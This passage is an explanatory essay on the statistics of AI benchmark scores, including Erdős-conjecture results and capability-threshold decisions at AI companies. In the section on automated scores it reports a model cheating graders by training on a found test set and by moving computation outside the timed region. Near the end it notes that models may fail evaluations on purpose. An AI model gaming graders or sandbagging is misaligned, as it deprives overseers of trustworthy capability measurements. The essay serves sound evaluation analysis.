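If a model has the same chance p of solving each conjecture, and the attempts are independent, it will fail at all 68 with probability (1 − p)⁶⁸. This probability is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/68) ≈ 4.3%.

A model that solves none of the 68 could therefore have a true solve rate of about 4%. The upper limit after n straight failures is approximately 3/n, which gives 4.4% here.

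The reported score of 3% represents 2 successes in 68, for which the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 10%. A model with a true rate at the bottom of this range would solve two or more conjectures only 2.5% of the time, and a model at the top would solve two or fewer equally rarely. The score is thus compatible with true rates that differ by a factor of more than 25.

The error bars on the Adamczewski and Bloom benchmark's results page show one standard error in each direction, which for a score of 2 out of 68 gives a range of roughly 0.9% to 5%. A reader who mistakes this for a 95% interval will think the result is about twice as precise as it is. For a model that solves nothing, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, so the error bar disappears even though the true rate could be 4%.

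These intervals treat the 68 conjectures as a random sample from a larger collection. If we care only about these 68, the uncertainty comes from luck within each attempt, and another run at $300 would probably also produce two solutions, because every success on the other conjectures cost more. If we care about other problems too, even the wider interval may be too narrow, because some of the conjectures are related. Seven concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that a single insight could settle all seven, though they would find that surprising.

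### How the budget changes the answer

Further attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total, raised the number of conjectures GPT-6 Astra solved from two to five. Sorting the successful attempts by cost shows how that number depends on the spending limit.

| Spending limit per attempt | Conjectures solved at least once within the limit |
|---|---|
| $50 | 1 |
| $200 | 2 |
| $300 | 2 |
| $400 | 3 |
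| $500 | 4 |
| $700 | 5 |

This table is only a rough guide, because a model told its budget was $50 would have worked differently, and the number of attempts varied. But it shows that "GPT-6 Astra solves 3% of these conjectures" is incomplete without "for up to $300 each, in one attempt". Calling 5 out of 68 a score of 7% would also be misleading, since the evaluators kept trying in ways the benchmark's rules don't allow.

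Even the extra attempts don't establish what the model can't do. It failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, but each conjecture got only two to five of those attempts. If the model has a one-in-three chance of solving a conjecture on each attempt, it will still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

A larger budget is only one way to get more out of a model. *Elicitation* is evaluators' term for finding the prompts, tools and setup that bring out a model's full ability. When Epoch AI launched its set of open problems, it planned to try techniques from recent well-known AI discoveries, in case its standard setup was limiting the models.

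### Similar problems and comparisons with people

A model's results on one set of open problems may not carry over to another. For example, Claude Fable 5 scored very differently on OEIS Open and FrontierMath Erdős.

A list of open problems also leaves out the ones that AI has already solved. Bloom estimates that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this caliber before he made his selection. If the list had included four of these and GPT-6 Astra had solved them all, the model would have scored 6 out of 72, or 8%, instead of 3%. As AI solves more problems and designers replace them with harder ones, a new model can be much better than its predecessor and still get the same score.

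Comparisons with people have a similar difficulty. On a list of unsolved problems, people start with a score of zero, so a model cannot lose. First Proof's problems have the opposite bias, because the contributors had already proved every result and a model can at best tie. A fair comparison would give people and models the same new problems with the same time and tools, as TasteVal does for AI research. Even a clear win would be evidence only about those tasks and participants, not about reasoning in general.

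### Why a success certifies more than a failure

One correct solution is enough to show that a system can solve a problem. To show that it can't, an evaluator has to rule out every other explanation for its failure. The problem may have no solution, the answer key may be wrong (as the FrontierMath audit often found), the budget may be too small, or the system may have been unlucky.

Even with perfect items, ruling out a rare success is expensive. Showing that a solve rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 straight failures, which would cost $900,000 at $300 per attempt. The result would still apply only to the setup that the evaluator used.

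The same arithmetic applies to tests for bad behavior. If a model behaves well in 300 out of 300 tests, it might still misbehave in 1% of similar situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns, in an update to its alignment section, that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### What a fixed benchmark repairs

Announcements of AI discoveries often support only the claim that a system solved a problem once. Tao points out four faults in this evidence:

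- Developers and users announce successes but not failures.
- They often don't disclose the number of attempts or the cost of computing.
- They often don't disclose how much people helped.
- It is often unclear how much of the solution was already in the literature.

Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically tests different models on the same problems. So when one model solves a famous problem, we don't know whether its competitors or last year's models could have solved it too.

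The rules of their benchmark correct all of these faults except the one concerning the literature. The fixed list shows how many problems a model failed to solve, the spending limit makes the cost known, and every model works on the same conjectures without human guidance. OpenAI corrected some of these faults without a benchmark by reporting figures on attempts and computing for its October release.

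Open problems avoid the literature problem only until someone publishes a solution. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore suggest that future evaluators leave out every conjecture solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. Removing the 17 solved by late October would leave 51 and raise the upper limit for a model that solves none from 4.3% to 5.7%.

### Threshold decisions at AI companies

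Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks set capability thresholds and call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. To treat a model as below a threshold, a company needs evidence that the model can't do what the threshold describes. For AI research and development, the concern is that AI will speed up its own improvement so much that people can't manage the risks in time.

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of this kind. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the case relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, none of which Anthropic had published in full. In its original review, METR (2026) found that the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing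 response as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Anthropic then assessed Claude Mythos Preview with research tasks, a staff survey and examples of where it fell short of research staff. *Autonomy Threat Models*, an online summary of the assessment, reports that the model exceeded top human performance on every task, so the automated tests no longer helped to distinguish models. But only one of the 18 staff members surveyed thought it could replace an entry-level researcher. Staff saw gaps in areas such as its taste and its handling of ambiguous tasks. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

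If those 18 people were a random sample of the staff, the share who thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher could be from 0.1% to 27%. A larger survey would narrow this range, but it would still measure opinions. METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

The automated scores also needed human judgment. *Section 2*, another part of the same summary, describes two new ways Mythos Preview cheated. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test set and trained on it. In a task about speeding up the training of a language model, it moved the computation outside the part the grader timed. Anthropic excluded these attempts from the final scores.

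METR (2026), an outside evaluator, ran the newer Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and also couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fit the existing trend. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, and ran only a few tests of its own.

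METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", based primarily on one test, a questionnaire and an interview. METR also thought the model was unlikely to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. This second conclusion, unlike the first, requires a judgment about everything researchers do beyond verifiable tasks.

Other threshold decisions show the same pattern. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusals could run influence campaigns. The score fell in the range associated with a higher risk tier, but Anthropic said the test appeared to be saturated. Anthropic also judged Mythos 5 to be below its higher threshold for biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

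In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from an exercise in which experts graded reports that teams had written with Mythos 5.2's help. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but the graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model is below the threshold, but he objects that readers need to know what result would have put it above. He describes such decisions as ultimately "a function of vibes".

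OpenAI applied its cybersecurity threshold differently, announcing that test results and expert assessments meant it could not rule out "Critical" capabilities, which go beyond the "High" level it had assigned to earlier models. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the Critical level, meaning it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems. Before the release, OpenAI planned to initially limit the most advanced of these capabilities to a group of testers. Adding safeguards for capabilities that can't be ruled out makes sense when tests are better at showing what a model can do than what it can't.

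### Is AI research speeding up at Anthropic?

For its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to judge how much AI was speeding up its research, which is harder to test than whether a model can complete a task. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the speedup as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true factor above 2 plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

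METR investigated further at Anthropic for 11 weeks. One of its main measures was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method affected the result more than random error within any one method.

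Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR gave two possible reasons: earlier scores may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's models, or those models may be less tuned to benchmarks than their competitors. The first reason would mean the true speedup was smaller than 1.9. Choosing between them requires evidence from outside the index.

An index also can't show what caused a speedup. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Readers outside the company therefore have to rely on METR's judgment as well as its measurements.

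### Can checkable tests still rule out danger?

An evaluator can use a low score to certify that a model poses little risk if the danger depends on a step that a program can check, and the model fails at that step by a wide margin. If a model can't fix difficult bugs in training software, even with good tools and many attempts, it is very unlikely to be able to run an AI research project alone. METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 helped convince METR that the risk was low, though Anthropic's report had not. This approach should keep working for models that are well behind the leading ones.

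Better tests could extend this certification to stronger models. A timed contest has no maximum score, so it can still separate models that would all pass an ordinary test. For its main test of Mythos 5.2, METR used a restricted version of one such contest, to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Very hard problems also leave room to measure stronger models, as GPT-6 Astra's 66 unsolved Erdős conjectures show. An evaluator can combine such tests with the trend across earlier models, which is informative if the threshold is still far away.

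The argument against relying on such tests is that the leading models now pass most of the steps that are easy to check. In a LessWrong discussion on wunan's page, a comment about an earlier system card argued that nearly saturated AI research tests and staff reports of large productivity gains provided very little evidence against an imminent acceleration. Another comment questioned the reported gains because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Even if the gains are overstated, the tests still can't rule anything out.

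Saturation can also hide differences between models. Epoch AI found that near-saturated benchmarks contributed to confusion about whether GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at developing exploits.

Harder tests wouldn't solve every problem. METR criticized Anthropic's February argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A model could provide that speedup while still failing at tasks that require good judgment. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, similarly objects that much of the evidence for METR's later estimate comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complex work.

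A model might also fail on purpose, so a checker can confirm that an answer is wrong without showing whether the model could have given the right one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes and may have stronger covert capabilities.

For the leading models of late 2026, a high score on a checkable test is good evidence that a model needs more safeguards, but a low score no longer seems enough to show that it doesn't. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as past its threshold for AI research, while Anthropic and METR judged the immediate risk from the July models to be low. These positions are partly compatible, because an early warning threshold is useful only if models cross it before the risk becomes high. Companies could reduce such disputes by publishing, before they test a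 model, which results would change their decision.

### Checklist for reading a reported score

1. Which claim is the score supposed to support: one success, a rate, performance on other problems, an inability, or superiority to people?
2. How many items and attempts were there, and does the report include all the failures? For zero successes in n independent attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n.
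3. What budget, tools and human help did the system have, and would more of them probably change the result?
4. Could the system have guessed the answers, found them online or seen them in training?
5. Who has checked the items, and how many errors did they find? A perfect system may not be able to score 100%.
6. Who chose the items, and had designers already removed problems that AI could solve?
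7. If the score supports a safety decision, what score would have led to a different decision, and did the company specify it in advance?
8. How much of the conclusion comes from surveys, interviews or unpublished evidence instead of the score?
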